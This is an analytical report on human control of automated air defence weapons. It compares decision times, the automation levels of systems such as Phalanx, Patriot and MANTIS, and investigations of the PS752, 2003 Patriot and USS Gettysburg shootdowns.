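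### How the examples compare with published times

The 45 seconds in the drone example are in line with an estimate by Doroftei and her colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. They write that operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond in cases such as a drone carrying explosives or entering an airfield. That figure includes detection, so the time for judgement is shorter. Of the delays they list, slow sensor updates, slow fusion and poor links between different makers' equipment add to machine time, while heavy workload, distrust of the automation and unnecessary verification steps use up the operator's time.

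Doroftei and colleagues also propose measuring how long an operator takes to acknowledge an alert, how long the camera takes to show a selected track, and how long it takes to reach a verified judgement of "threat" or "harmless". Crews could use these times in a calculation like the one above. They report that the measures distinguished between interfaces in trials, but the paper does not give the times.

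An old US Army experiment is still a useful source of measured times under load. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) describes a 1975 simulation with three officers and six enlisted soldiers. The crews worked in a prototype command post for longer-range missile units, where one operator identified aircraft and another assigned a missile unit to each hostile one. Over six nights, the computer recorded every switch they pressed as aircraft arrived in waves of different sizes.

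Identifying a hostile aircraft and assigning a unit to it took 208 seconds on average. The identification operator slowed by about two seconds for each additional aircraft in the wave. The assignment operator's times were already rising steeply in waves of eight and peaked at 176 seconds per aircraft in waves of sixteen. In larger waves they fell to about 100 seconds, but the crews also assigned units to a smaller share of the aircraft they had identified, about 49% in waves of 25 or more compared with about 70% in small and medium waves. Jorgensen and Strub suspect that the operators had switched to quicker but poorer ways of choosing.

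The 208 seconds are not comparable with the 45 in the drone example, because the equipment is half a century old and the task included coordinating several distant missile units. The identification task was also easier than a real one. When the simulation changed a symbol, the operator selected the track and pressed the right keys to reveal whether it was friendly or hostile, so the times are a poor guide to how long it takes to weigh doubtful evidence. System problems and errors on the simulation tapes also prevented the researchers from counting how many friendly aircraft the crews had engaged by mistake, the most important number here. The study is more useful for showing that human performance did not decline evenly with load. One operator's job became overloaded well before the other's, and faster responses at the highest load went with more unfinished work.

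Recent accounts from the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen have fired missiles and drones at ships, describe much shorter times. According to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, destroyer crews often have "only seconds" to decide whether to engage and with what. Task & Purpose, a military news site, says the same of the crew of the USS *Carney*. Neither report gives an exact time or says what point it is measured from. Task & Purpose also describes an attack with twelve drones and two cruise missiles spread over ten hours, an average of one every 43 minutes. The crew would have had far less time for each decision if all fourteen had come within a minute, so the number of targets is of little use without their spacing.

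In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's automated close-in gun shot it down. US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials quoted in *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* (Liebermann and Bertrand). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such missiles as around 1,100 km/h, or about 306 m/s, which is close to the speed of the invented missile above. At that speed, a missile covers eight miles in about 42 seconds and one mile in about 5.

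These figures show how quickly a margin disappears, but not how long the crew had to decide. Working that out would require knowing when the ship first had a usable track and whether the crew tried another weapon first. The official who confirmed the incident in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to say why the ship had used its gun rather than a longer-range missile.

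### Does speed make automation unavoidable?

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that computers can shorten the steps before a decision almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. The article limits this argument to a specific class of decisions and accepts that people should make most others. How well the argument holds for air defence depends on the target.

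The case for automatic fire is strong against missiles, rockets and shells. The operator in the example has 5 seconds and needs 10 for one check, and even if the machine took no time, the operator would have only 20. Requiring a button press would not produce a judgement in such a case. The operator also has less to judge. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, that he can identify a missile from Yemen by its origin and speed. This may partly explain why automatic guns against incoming projectiles have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons, a difference noted in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that is otherwise critical of such weapons.

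But the 5-second deadline applies only if the object really is a missile, and the operator learns that from the system's label and track. An airliner at cruising speed covers about 250 metres per second, not much less than the missile in the example. If the system wrongly labels an airliner as a missile, the operator also gets a false deadline, and is then less likely to make the check that would expose the error. The argument from speed is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the target belongs to the fast class, and that evidence should include more than speed.

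The argument is weak for a single slow drone seen early. Forty-five seconds is enough to study the image and ask a neighbouring unit whether the drone is theirs. Drones are also harder to identify than missiles, so a person's judgement can contribute more. The officer who found missiles easy to recognise told Ziezulewicz that drones "act like airplanes", which can be friendly or hostile. Bode and Watts trace the loss of human control to faster aircraft and missiles, which repeatedly cut the time for a response, but they deny that further automation is inevitable. Slow drones give that denial some support. The drone in the example flies at 50 m/s, slower than Second World War fighters, and its speed is less of a problem than its small size, which delays detection.

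Automating some steps can give the operator more time. In both examples, cutting the machine's time from 15 seconds to 5 did this without automating the decision to fire. CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that software that speeds up tasks such as target identification does not by itself make a weapon fully autonomous. But faster identification helps the operator only if they use some of the saved time to check the result.

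The argument becomes strong again when many targets arrive at once, even if they are slow drones. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that selecting, verifying and re-interrogating tracks is hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with fifteen, and harder still with missiles and drones among them. Jorgensen and Strub had expected crews to work manually until the number of tracks overwhelmed them, then hand control to the computer while keeping the power to override it. They designed their experiment to find that point.

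Under this plan, the crew hands over identification and choice when the sky is most crowded, which is also when friendly aircraft are likely to be up and tracks are easiest to confuse. The crew can still override the system, but that power is of little use when they already cannot keep up.

Saturation also depends on how many people share the work. Two operators with a camera each could make eight 10-second checks in the 45 seconds, more than enough for six drones, so the shortage of time is partly a staffing decision. The French Ministry of Armed Forces' *Système RAPIDFire S40SA*, a catalogue page for a naval gun, lists among its main assets that a single operator handles identification, engagement and firing. But coordinating extra people takes time. In the 1975 experiment, assignment took 131 seconds when the officer stood behind the operators and directed them, and 92 seconds when he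 sat at the console and entered his own decisions. Two operators who are each responsible for three drones would probably lose less time than a chain of people who must agree on all six.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, favour "management by consent", which puts a person in the loop, because it keeps the operator engaged. They would allow "management by exception", which puts the person on the loop, when the available time approaches zero. They work for a company that specialises in how people and systems fit together, and they propose this rule without having tested it. In the example, consent would apply whenever the time available per target exceeded the time needed for a proper check. One slow drone would leave ample time, but six would leave 2.5 seconds too little for each.

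*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, doubts that supervision by exception can work at all, claiming that automation bias, short decision windows and the gap between human and machine speed turn it into rubber-stamping. The arithmetic for the missile supports this. For the single drone, lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, so the claim has to rest on how people treat a machine's output when they have time to question it. Later sections cover the evidence on that.

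### How units can use the time from earlier detection

Seeing a target farther out adds more decision time when the target is slow. One extra kilometre adds 20 seconds against the drone in the example and just over 3 against the missile. If the radar had a usable track of the drones at 6 km rather than 4, the decision time would rise from 45 seconds to 85. One operator could then check each of the six drones for 10 seconds and have 25 seconds left for a failed handoff or a radio call.

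The same 40 seconds can be used up by a larger task. If a commander responds to the better radar by giving the operator a second site to protect, and twelve drones arrive instead of six, the operator has about 7 seconds for each drone, slightly less than before. Protecting more with the same crew may be a sound choice, but it leaves the crew no extra time to think.

The early seconds are also less useful for visual checks. At 6 km the drone covers only about 44% as many camera pixels as at 4 km, so an operator who looks straight away may see a dot and have to look again later. The crew can better use that time for checks that don't depend on the image, such as asking nearby units what they are flying or comparing the track with known flight plans. Unless the crew has arranged beforehand for someone to answer these enquiries quickly, it may spend the extra 40 seconds waiting for a reply.

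## Which steps do fielded systems automate, and what does the operator still decide?

A reply about a doubtful track helps only if the crew can still act on it, which depends on the system's operating mode. Bode and Watts describe two modes that air defence systems generally have. In manual mode, the operator authorises each launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system finds targets and fires at them within limits that people set beforehand, while the operator watches and can stop it.

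The Phalanx naval gun has both modes. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, the companion to Watts and Bode's report (2021), describes the sequence in automatic mode. The search radar picks up an approaching object, and software starts a track and gives it a priority. The software then confirms the object as a threat, and the fire-control radar locks on to it. The gun opens fire at a range chosen by the software and continues until the threat is gone. Then it either turns to the next target or stops firing and keeps searching. The crew doesn't have to press anything during this sequence but can override it.

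In manual mode, the operator fires the gun, but only after the system has detected the target, tracked it, identified it as a threat and recommended firing.

The operator's role also changes with the kind of target. A later version of Phalanx added control stations where operators can watch and identify a target before engaging it. According to the catalogue, the manufacturer Raytheon intends these for helicopters and fast boats at sea, and for confirming threats on land. Dutch media reported that an upgrade to the Goalkeeper, another naval gun, made its automatic functions faster and also let operators track and engage fast surface craft manually. Both upgrades gave operators more to do against targets other than incoming missiles.

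### Six systems, step by step

The sources for this comparison vary in quality. The source for Phalanx is an official public fact file, the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). For MANTIS, a German gun system, and the Pantsir-S1, a Russian vehicle with guns and missiles, Watts and Bode rely mainly on companies, analysts and the press. For Iron Dome, Bode and Watts quote Human Rights Watch, which wrote in 2012 that people at most accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. The Kongsberg weapon station, mentioned earlier for its two handoffs, is a gun that a gunner operates from a screen. SKY SPHERE is a counter-drone system that appears in New Geopolitics' *Next-generation Counter-Drone Systems* (2025).

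"Machine" in the table means that the system can perform the step in the mode named, and a dash marks a step left open.

| System | Detect | Hand off | Identify | Prioritise | Aim | Release | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Machine | Machine, from search radar to fire-control radar | Machine judges whether the object is a threat | Machine | Machine | Machine; crew can override | US Navy; manufacturers |
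| MANTIS, once activated | Machine | — | Crew classifies the air picture before activation | — | Machine | Machine; crew can shut it down | Manufacturer, analysts and German military, via Watts and Bode |
| Pantsir-S1, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | — | Machine, according to unnamed military sources | Machine | Machine | Manufacturer, arms exporter and Russian press, via Watts and Bode |
| Iron Dome | — | — | — | Machine proposes a plan | — | Crew accepts or overrides, if it is involved at all | Human Rights Watch, via Bode and Watts |
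| Kongsberg weapon station with radar | Distant radar | Machine, from radar to radar to sight | Gunner sees the target in the sight | — | — | Gunner | Manufacturer, via Unmanned Airspace |
| SKY SPHERE | External sensors | External cue | — | — | Machine, in the final approach | — | New Geopolitics |

The identification column is the least certain. The US Navy writes that Phalanx automatically "evaluates" targets, but evaluating a threat is a narrower task than identifying an aircraft. Software can correctly calculate that an object is low, fast and heading for the ship without establishing whose it is.

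New Geopolitics lists "external cueing and autonomous terminal engagement" among SKY SPHERE's features, meaning that another sensor directs it to the target and it completes the attack by itself. A gun's operator can do nothing about a shell after firing it, but an interceptor that flies to its target could, in principle, let the operator call it off on the way. AeroVironment says that operators of its Switchblade 300, a small attack drone for ground targets, must approve each strike and can "wave off" the weapon if, for example, a civilian appears. Without such a function, the operator's approval is final once an interceptor launches. To use one, the operator needs a picture from the interceptor and enough time to react to it.

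### What "fully automatic" can mean

General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a sales brochure, describes Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that can perform every step from search to kill assessment with complete autonomy. Thales claims that its Goalkeeper performs the entire process from surveillance to destruction, including choosing the next target. These claims conflict unless the companies mean different things, and both companies have commercial reasons to make their products sound advanced.

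Sometimes only the machinery is automatic. Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, calls the operation of the AK-630M-2 naval gun "fully automated, except for the belt filling and loading operations". This describes the gun mount, so a reader cannot tell from it who chooses the target. Bode and Watts warn that "autonomous" may refer to a system's ability to work without the rest of the air defence network. When Rosoboronexport advertises "autonomous operation" for the Pantsir-S1, it may mean that the vehicle needs no outside command post. In that case, a crew working alone would have fewer people to ask about a doubtful track, whichever mode it used.

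Watts and Bode may read too much into a description of the French Crotale missile system. They place its operator "on the loop", with only a time-limited veto. According to the passage they quote in support, all functions from detection to tracking are automatic, and the operator can override the software's choice of *sensor*. This override is useful because a second sensor may reveal a mistake, but it is not a veto over firing. The passage also does not specify who releases the missile.

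The Pantsir reports concern automation of the analysis done before a target reaches the operator. In 2018, Russian media described an automated control system that would let air defence units respond while "bypassing the stage of analysis at command posts". In 2020, unnamed military sources told Russian media that the software weighed the position and danger of each target and selected the best tactic. If the reports are accurate, a Pantsir operator who still approves every shot would be approving the result of analysis that people at command posts used to do, and fewer people would have examined the target before it appeared on the operator's screen.

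Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament in 2014 that systems such as Phalanx acquire their own targets but that a person must authorise the release of the weapon. This official statement could mean either that someone approves each engagement, which would put a person "in the loop", or that someone authorises automatic fire by switching the gun to that mode, which would put a person "on the loop".

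In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Watts concludes that researchers can get a general idea from open sources of how a system could use automation, but generally cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. By that standard, the table lists claims about what the systems can do, some of them official, and does not confirm how crews use them in action.

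The strongest public evidence about operating modes comes from accidents. In 1996, the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. A review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire too early. But accidents do not always reveal the mode. Writing a year after an Iranian crew shot down flight PS752, Bode and Watts could only infer that the crew's Tor missile system had probably been in manual mode.

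### Decisions before, during and after an attack

The person at the console makes only some of the decisions that determine whether a weapon fires. The table below lists the main decisions and who typically makes them.

| When | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which speeds, courses and other features make an object a target | Designers and programmers, sometimes commanders |
| Before | Where the system may fire and which corridors are safe for friendly and civilian aircraft | Commanders and airspace planners |
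| Before | Which mode to use, and for how long | Commander or crew |
| During | Whether to accept, correct or question the identification | Operator |
| During | Whether to consent, veto or hold fire | Operator or commander |
| During | Whether to change the sensor or mode, or shut the system down | Operator |
| After | Whether the target is gone | Machine or crew |
| After | Whether to fire again, move to the next target or stop | Machine in automatic mode, otherwise crew |
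| After | Whether to change the criteria, zones or mode | Commanders and engineers |

The people who choose a system's target criteria can settle a lot before an operator sits down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system treats any approaching object above a set speed as a missile. Missiles average 300 m/s and aircraft 230 m/s, both with a standard deviation of 20 m/s. If the programmers set the limit at 280 m/s, the system misses about 16% of the missiles and mistakes 0.6% of the aircraft for missiles. If they lower it to 260 m/s, the system misses only about 2% of the missiles but mistakes nearly 7% of the aircraft for missiles.

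If a hundred aircraft pass for every missile, the lower limit produces about seven false missiles for each real one, so the operator should expect most recommendations to be wrong. With the higher limit, the operator sees slightly more real missiles than false ones. Both operators have the same button and the same rules, and neither can tell from a single symbol which situation applies.

Real systems use more than speed. Patriot, a longer-range missile system, classifies tracks by features such as flight profile, point of origin and compliance with airspace orders. But the trade-off remains because, as Bode and Watts explain, a system with very precise criteria misses a missile that flies a little more slowly or from a slightly different angle than expected. Designers therefore define a range of possible targets instead of an exact description. The British inquiry into one of the accidents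 in the next section found that Patriot's criteria were too broad in 2003, because they covered anti-radar missiles found worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have.

Crews also decide, perhaps without noticing, how long to leave a system in automatic mode. Suppose the software mistakes one harmless object in a thousand for a target, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is about 1% if ten harmless objects cross the zone while the system is in automatic mode, and about 39% if five hundred do. The risk of switching on automatic mode therefore depends heavily on how busy the sky is and when someone switches it off. Bode and Watts raise a similar concern about how long a system stays on and how many targets it can engage before a person next intervenes.

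According to Watts and Bode, MANTIS operators assess and classify the objects in the air before deciding whether to activate the system. Once active, it can fire without human approval, but operators can shut it down rapidly if it makes a targeting error, or if the situation or a target's status changes. The crew's most careful assessment therefore comes before automatic fire begins. If an aircraft enters the area after that, a person will judge it only if someone is still watching closely enough to notice it.

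In manual mode, the crew has a natural point to reconsider when an engagement ends. Automatic mode can remove that point. Phalanx assesses the result of its own engagement and moves to the next target without a new decision from the crew, who must interrupt a running process if they want to reconsider.

Militaries can also respond to an accident by requiring consent from outside the unit that fires. After Patriot units shot down friendly jets in 2003, new rules required the units to get specific authorisation from the air force's controlling authority before engaging. This added a second judgement, but Bode and Watts cite the view of John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, that it "took Patriot out of the fight", because engagements with ballistic missiles left too little time to ask for authorisation.

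### What one button press can mean

Bode and Watts use five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last two columns of the table compare their labels with the more common military usage, in which the label depends on what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | If nobody acts | Bode and Watts's label | Common label |
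|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Leaves the choice of target to people | Deliberates about a specific target and starts the attack | No shot | In the loop | In the loop |
| b | Suggests a list of targets | Chooses one | No shot | In the loop | In the loop |
| c | Selects a target | Approves the selection | No shot | On the loop | In the loop |
| d | Selects a target and allows limited time for a veto | Stops the attack or lets it proceed | Shot | On the loop | On the loop |
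| e | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Shot | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

Suppose an operator presses "engage" on track 14. At level a, the operator has studied the track, compared it with the camera image and decided to attack it. At level b, the operator has picked track 14 from five that the software suggested, and could not have picked a drone missing from that list, whether friendly or hostile. At level c, track 14 was the only proposal, and the operator has accepted it. A log that recorded only "operator consented" would be accurate in all three cases. At level d, the system can fire without a press, so it can count the operator's silence as consent. The silent operator may have checked the target and agreed, may still be checking it, or may be looking at another screen.

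These levels do not match the names of modes well. Bode and Watts link manual mode to levels a and b, but the Phalanx operator in manual mode fires on the system's recommendation, which is level c. Someone who hears that a gun was "in manual" may therefore overestimate how active the gunner was.

Descriptions of Patriot's automatic mode show how easily writers can confuse levels c and d. Bode and Watts first quote a think tank's statement that only the final launch decision requires human interaction, but later report that once an operator has put the system in "ready" status, it can open fire without further human action. If the operator is distracted, the system cannot launch under the first description but can under the second.

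Levels c and d have opposite results if the operator does nothing. Bode and Watts's argument that approval at machine speed becomes "a de facto time-restricted veto" would erase this difference, so it is wrong as a claim about the mechanism.

The claim is more plausible as one about behaviour. If commanders train operators to approve every recommendation unless they see a reason to refuse, and there is too little time to look for reasons, operators will approve the same targets at level c that they would have let pass at level d. Whether this happens depends on training and time as well as on the button. It would not happen with the slow drone in the previous section's example if the operator used the 45 seconds to examine the picture and make a radio call.

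### What the catalogue of 28 systems can show

The catalogue is Bode and Watts's evidence for how far automation has spread. It covers eleven close-in systems, eleven area-defence systems and six defences against ballistic missiles. At least sixty states have operated one or more of them. Bode and Watts wanted to cover all three types, the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and designs from the 1970s to the present. They also deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others had called unproblematic, and systems involved in shooting down airliners. The published catalogue's table of contents, however, has only twenty-seven entries and omits Iron Dome. The selection is useful for close description, but it is not a sound basis for estimating what share of the world's systems leave a given decision to people.

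The catalogue describes each system's automatic functions and upgrades in words and assigns no scores. It draws on company publicity, defence ministries, think tanks, news reports and existing databases. Bode and Watts acknowledge that many capabilities are secret, that armies and companies rarely publish failed tests, and that rules of engagement can prevent crews from using functions their equipment has. They call their entries "more indicative rather than as definite". They also cite an observation that arms companies exaggerate autonomy in marketing and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations. Because much of the catalogue comes from marketing, it probably overstates automation more often than it understates it.

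Where data allow, the catalogue gives two indirect measures of human control. The first is the number of targets a system can track or engage at once, which indicates how crowded the operator's screen could become but not its usual load. The second is response time, the interval between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode. Many of the close-in systems have a reported response time of around six seconds, and Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate and abort an attack in that time.

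Their question is fair if the system fires as soon as it can, but response time measures only how quickly the machine can act. In manual mode, a faster machine leaves the crew more time, as the previous section showed. In automatic mode, a system may track a target for some time before firing, and the crew can intervene during that wait. Phalanx, for example, waits until the target reaches a range set by its software. A short response time is therefore good evidence that a system *can* leave almost no time for a veto, but weak evidence that it usually does.

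Bode and Watts also use the catalogue to support a historical claim. They argue that software updates over several decades left operators with roles that are "minimal" and yet "impossibly complex", and that a reduced human role came to seem normal because states accepted each step without much public debate. The catalogue cannot distinguish this history from one in which commanders bought automatic modes as a reserve and seldom used them, because automatic functions would have spread in both. The evidence that human control has failed comes from the accidents their report examines, which were rare and serious enough to be investigated.

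### The case that people exercise control earlier

The best argument against Bode and Watts is that the console may be a poor place for human judgement. The people who choose the zones and target criteria can take days to study flight schedules, ask lawyers, run tests and have a colleague check the settings, but the operator can do none of this in the last few seconds. A commander who has good reason to believe that no friendly aircraft are nearby, and who for the next ten minutes allows a ship's gun to destroy anything flying towards the ship at missile speed, may have thought more carefully than an operator who hurriedly approves a dozen engagements.

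American statements at the United Nations support this way of thinking. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for talks on autonomous weapons, defines the main issue as ensuring that machines do what commanders and operators intend. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists three uses of autonomous functions: to help strike a target that a person has chosen, to inform the person's choice of target, and to select and engage targets the person did not know of when activating the weapon. An automatic gun fits the third use well, because the crew switches it on without knowing which missile will come but intends it to destroy any that does. On this view, a person can intend to attack a *kind* of target without having seen the individual one.

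How much the operator needs to decide also depends on the target. An incoming mortar bomb has nobody on board and no friendly owner to identify. Hesitating could kill the people underneath, while a mistaken shot at another bomb would waste ammunition. The crew can override the system if something looks wrong.

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty to secure meaningful human control over weapons, supports this case. In 2020 it concluded that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", citing their tight parameters, relatively controlled environments, focus on munitions and human override.

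Each part of the argument has a limit. The point about munitions is strong for mortar bombs but does not cover everything these weapons can fire at. General Dynamics advertises Phalanx for use against missiles, but also against aircraft, helicopters and small boats, which may have people aboard. The argument therefore supports automatic fire only when the criteria admit nothing but munitions, which depends on the gun's settings at the time.

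Tight parameters depend on the judgement of the people who set them. In the invented example, lowering the speed limit by 20 m/s multiplied the share of aircraft accepted as missiles by about eleven. The people who set the limits may also be working from an old forecast of where friendly aircraft will be. An operator can use the override to act on newer information, such as a radio call about an aircraft returning early, but only if the information arrives before the shot and the operator recognises that it concerns the target on the screen.

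Bode and Watts accept that limits on the weapon and its surroundings contribute to control, but not that these can compensate for a powerless operator. For control to be meaningful, they require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to examine the machine's decision and abort the attack. They also want operators to have sources of information beyond the system's own output. These conditions may be impossible to meet against an incoming mortar bomb. Applying them strictly would then rule out a defence that protects people at little risk to anyone else, which is difficult to accept. The conditions are much easier to defend for a weapon that fires at aircraft.

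### What would separate the two views

The rate at which operators refuse a system's recommendations does not, on its own, show how well they catch its mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One operator refuses 8 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Another refuses 28 at random and so catches an average of only 0.28 wrong ones. Both have a refusal rate of 2.8%. A rate of zero is just as ambiguous, because the system may have made no mistakes or the operator may never have looked for any.

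A useful log would therefore have to record what each target turned out to be. With that information, an analyst could separate the contribution of the earlier limits from that of the operator:

wrong shots = recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − share of wrong ones that the operator stops)

In the example, the first operator allows 2 wrong shots per 1,000 recommendations, and an operator who approved everything would allow 10. If tighter zones and criteria reduced the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 0.01%, an operator who approved everything would allow only 0.1, far fewer than the careful first operator allows with the looser settings. Limits that tight might also exclude real attackers, so the log would have to include missed targets.

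Defenders of earlier control predict that a small share of recommendations will be wrong if commanders set the limits well. Bode and Watts predict that operators will stop few of the wrong ones that remain. Both could be right about the same system. With reliable logs, analysts could tell whether the commanders' limits or the operators' checks were preventing wrong engagements, and whether a crew's confidence in that safeguard was justified.

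The records would also need to include the operating mode, how long the recommendation was on screen, and any other source the operator consulted before answering. An operator who approves after half a second with the camera picture closed has probably checked less than one who approves after twenty seconds and a radio call, even if both are correct. Combat alone may produce too few cases to compare, since Patriot made only eleven engagements in the 2003 war. Exercises could add more if the organisers inserted wrong recommendations without telling the crews when to expect them.

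Even perfect records would not settle all of the disagreement. Bode and Watts draw on the principle that people should deliberate about a target before every attack. Anyone who holds that principle will object to a system that fires without deliberation, even if it never hits the wrong aircraft. Someone who values human control mainly because it prevents mistakes will want to know how often the system makes them, and may accept very little human involvement if it almost never does.

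The public evidence is far from sufficient for such a comparison. Watts wrote in 2023 that researchers generally cannot verify from open sources whether an operator authorised a particular strike. If so, they cannot count refusals from those sources either. Watts recommends that governments release more information about how people and machines share the work, and offers as a model an American presentation to the United Nations expert group, which explains how the United States built automatic functions into its defence against rockets, artillery and mortars, and what part people play in operating it. A similar account could clear up ambiguities like the one in Lord Astor's statement by specifying whether a person approves each engagement or only the switch to automatic mode. It would still describe only how the system is supposed to work, so measuring how often operators catch its mistakes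 would require the logs.

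## What have investigations of mistaken shootings found?

When a crew fires at the wrong aircraft, investigators can sometimes study recordings, question the crew and reconstruct what each screen showed, using records that outside researchers lack. Governments don't always share the evidence or the findings. Iran gave Canadian investigators no access to the recorders of the launcher that shot down flight PS752, and the US Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its report on the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*. The fullest records come from accidents involving the *Gettysburg*'s missiles and the Patriot system, although both are area-defence rather than short-range weapons.

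### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew fired missiles at a Ukrainian airliner, flight PS752, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crew operated a Tor-M1 (also called the SA-15), a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

Iran blamed a series of errors, most of them by the operator. The vehicle's north reference was wrong by 105 degrees, according to Iran's final report (another Iranian report gives 107). The operator mistook the airliner for a threat and tried to contact the coordination centre that had to verify targets and approve each shot. He did not get through, and he fired without approval.

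A Canadian government forensic team examined this account. In *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of its report, the team accepts that an operator could have introduced such a large error but doubts Iran's explanation. Iran claimed that the error arose when the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54, but the team says such systems do not normally need realigning after so short a move. A crew that had switched the system off to carry it on a trailer might have needed to set north again, but the team found nothing to confirm that this caused the error.

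The airliner came from the airport to the south-east, but the wrong north would probably have made it appear on the display to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. A wrong north does not change an object's distance, speed or height. The team's missile experts point out in the next chapter, *Operator Action #2*, that the error should not have affected how the operator saw the aircraft's climb or airspeed. An airliner that has just taken off also flies far more slowly than at cruising height. The team did not know how precisely this vehicle displayed altitude.

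The error may also have affected where the operator looked. Crews often watch an assigned sector, which the display marks as a wedge. If this crew had an assigned sector, the wedge would have seemed to face Iraq, and the experts thought the operator may have fixated on targets inside it.

Other checks could have shown that the hostile identification was wrong. The airliner's transponder, the device that answers air traffic control's radar, worked until the first missile exploded. But Russian IFF equipment may not be able to read civilian transponders because it uses a different frequency band, and the team could not establish whether the vehicle had IFF at all. This type of vehicle also has a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, although glare near the horizon could have hidden them. Some countries mark civilian air lanes on the displays of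 older systems. The team could not determine whether the operator used any of these checks.

Iran claimed that the crew switched the system from standby to operation at 06:07. The airliner took off at 06:12, and its transponder data ended at 06:15. The operator therefore had at most about three minutes between take-off and the first explosion, and less than that to decide, because the missile needed time to reach the aircraft. That might have been enough time to look at a camera picture, but it left little time to repair a failed radio link.

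The team finds the standby claim hard to believe, because Iran also stated that its air defences were on high alert. Whether the claim is true also matters for the misalignment, because a crew that had watched the airport's traffic for an hour would have had a chance to notice routine departures that seemed to come from Iraq.

The team thinks someone should have noticed the misalignment, and that the misalignment alone should not have led to a launch. It based this judgement on what the equipment can do and what a competent military would require, rather than on a recording of what this operator saw. Canada was also not a neutral party, since many of the dead were its citizens or residents. The team makes a stronger case that Iran's account is incomplete. Iran excluded the actions of everyone above the operator from the scope of its report, so it did not explain how an operator near an international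 airport could be left without a working link to his command and still be able to fire.

### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley (2017) describes both incidents in *Patriot Wars*. He had worked on the system since the late 1970s, and after the accidents he led the army's efforts to improve the vigilance of its operators.

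In the first accident, the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The rules allowed a crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The Tornado's IFF, the only device that could have shown automatically that the aircraft was friendly, gave no reply. Information about friendly flights could have contradicted the classification, but the crew would have had to obtain it while apparently under attack.

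Commanders responded by trying to give people a chance to check again before each shot. They left the units in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

The second accident happened under this arrangement. The system reported a false ballistic missile track, which analysts later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he meant them to prepare, not to fire. He either did not know or forgot that the units were in automatic mode. The system already had a target and needed only a ready launcher, so the first available one fired. While searching for the reported missile, the interceptor's own seeker found the F-18 instead.

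Hawley believes that the launch crew did not know for certain that it had engaged the F-18. If he is right, nobody misidentified the jet, because the track on the screen was not the jet's. An IFF query aimed at the false track would have produced no friendly reply, because nothing was there. The useful checks would have been to ask whether another radar had detected the missile and whether "ready" meant "fire".

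An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that in both accidents the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

He traces that training to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot units first used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles. The army came home too confident in the system, he writes, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. The army's board later criticised the training for "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. Patriot worked in lower and busier airspace, where the same logic was more likely to misclassify a track.

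Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. He is therefore an unusually well-informed witness, but he also has a personal interest in a particular explanation. His account shows that the army encouraged trust in the system, but not how often crews with the same training rightly questioned a track.

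He also recalls a general's email that described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has watched an uneventful screen for hours has to work out the whole situation again before he can judge one track.

### USS *Gettysburg*

In December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, it fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

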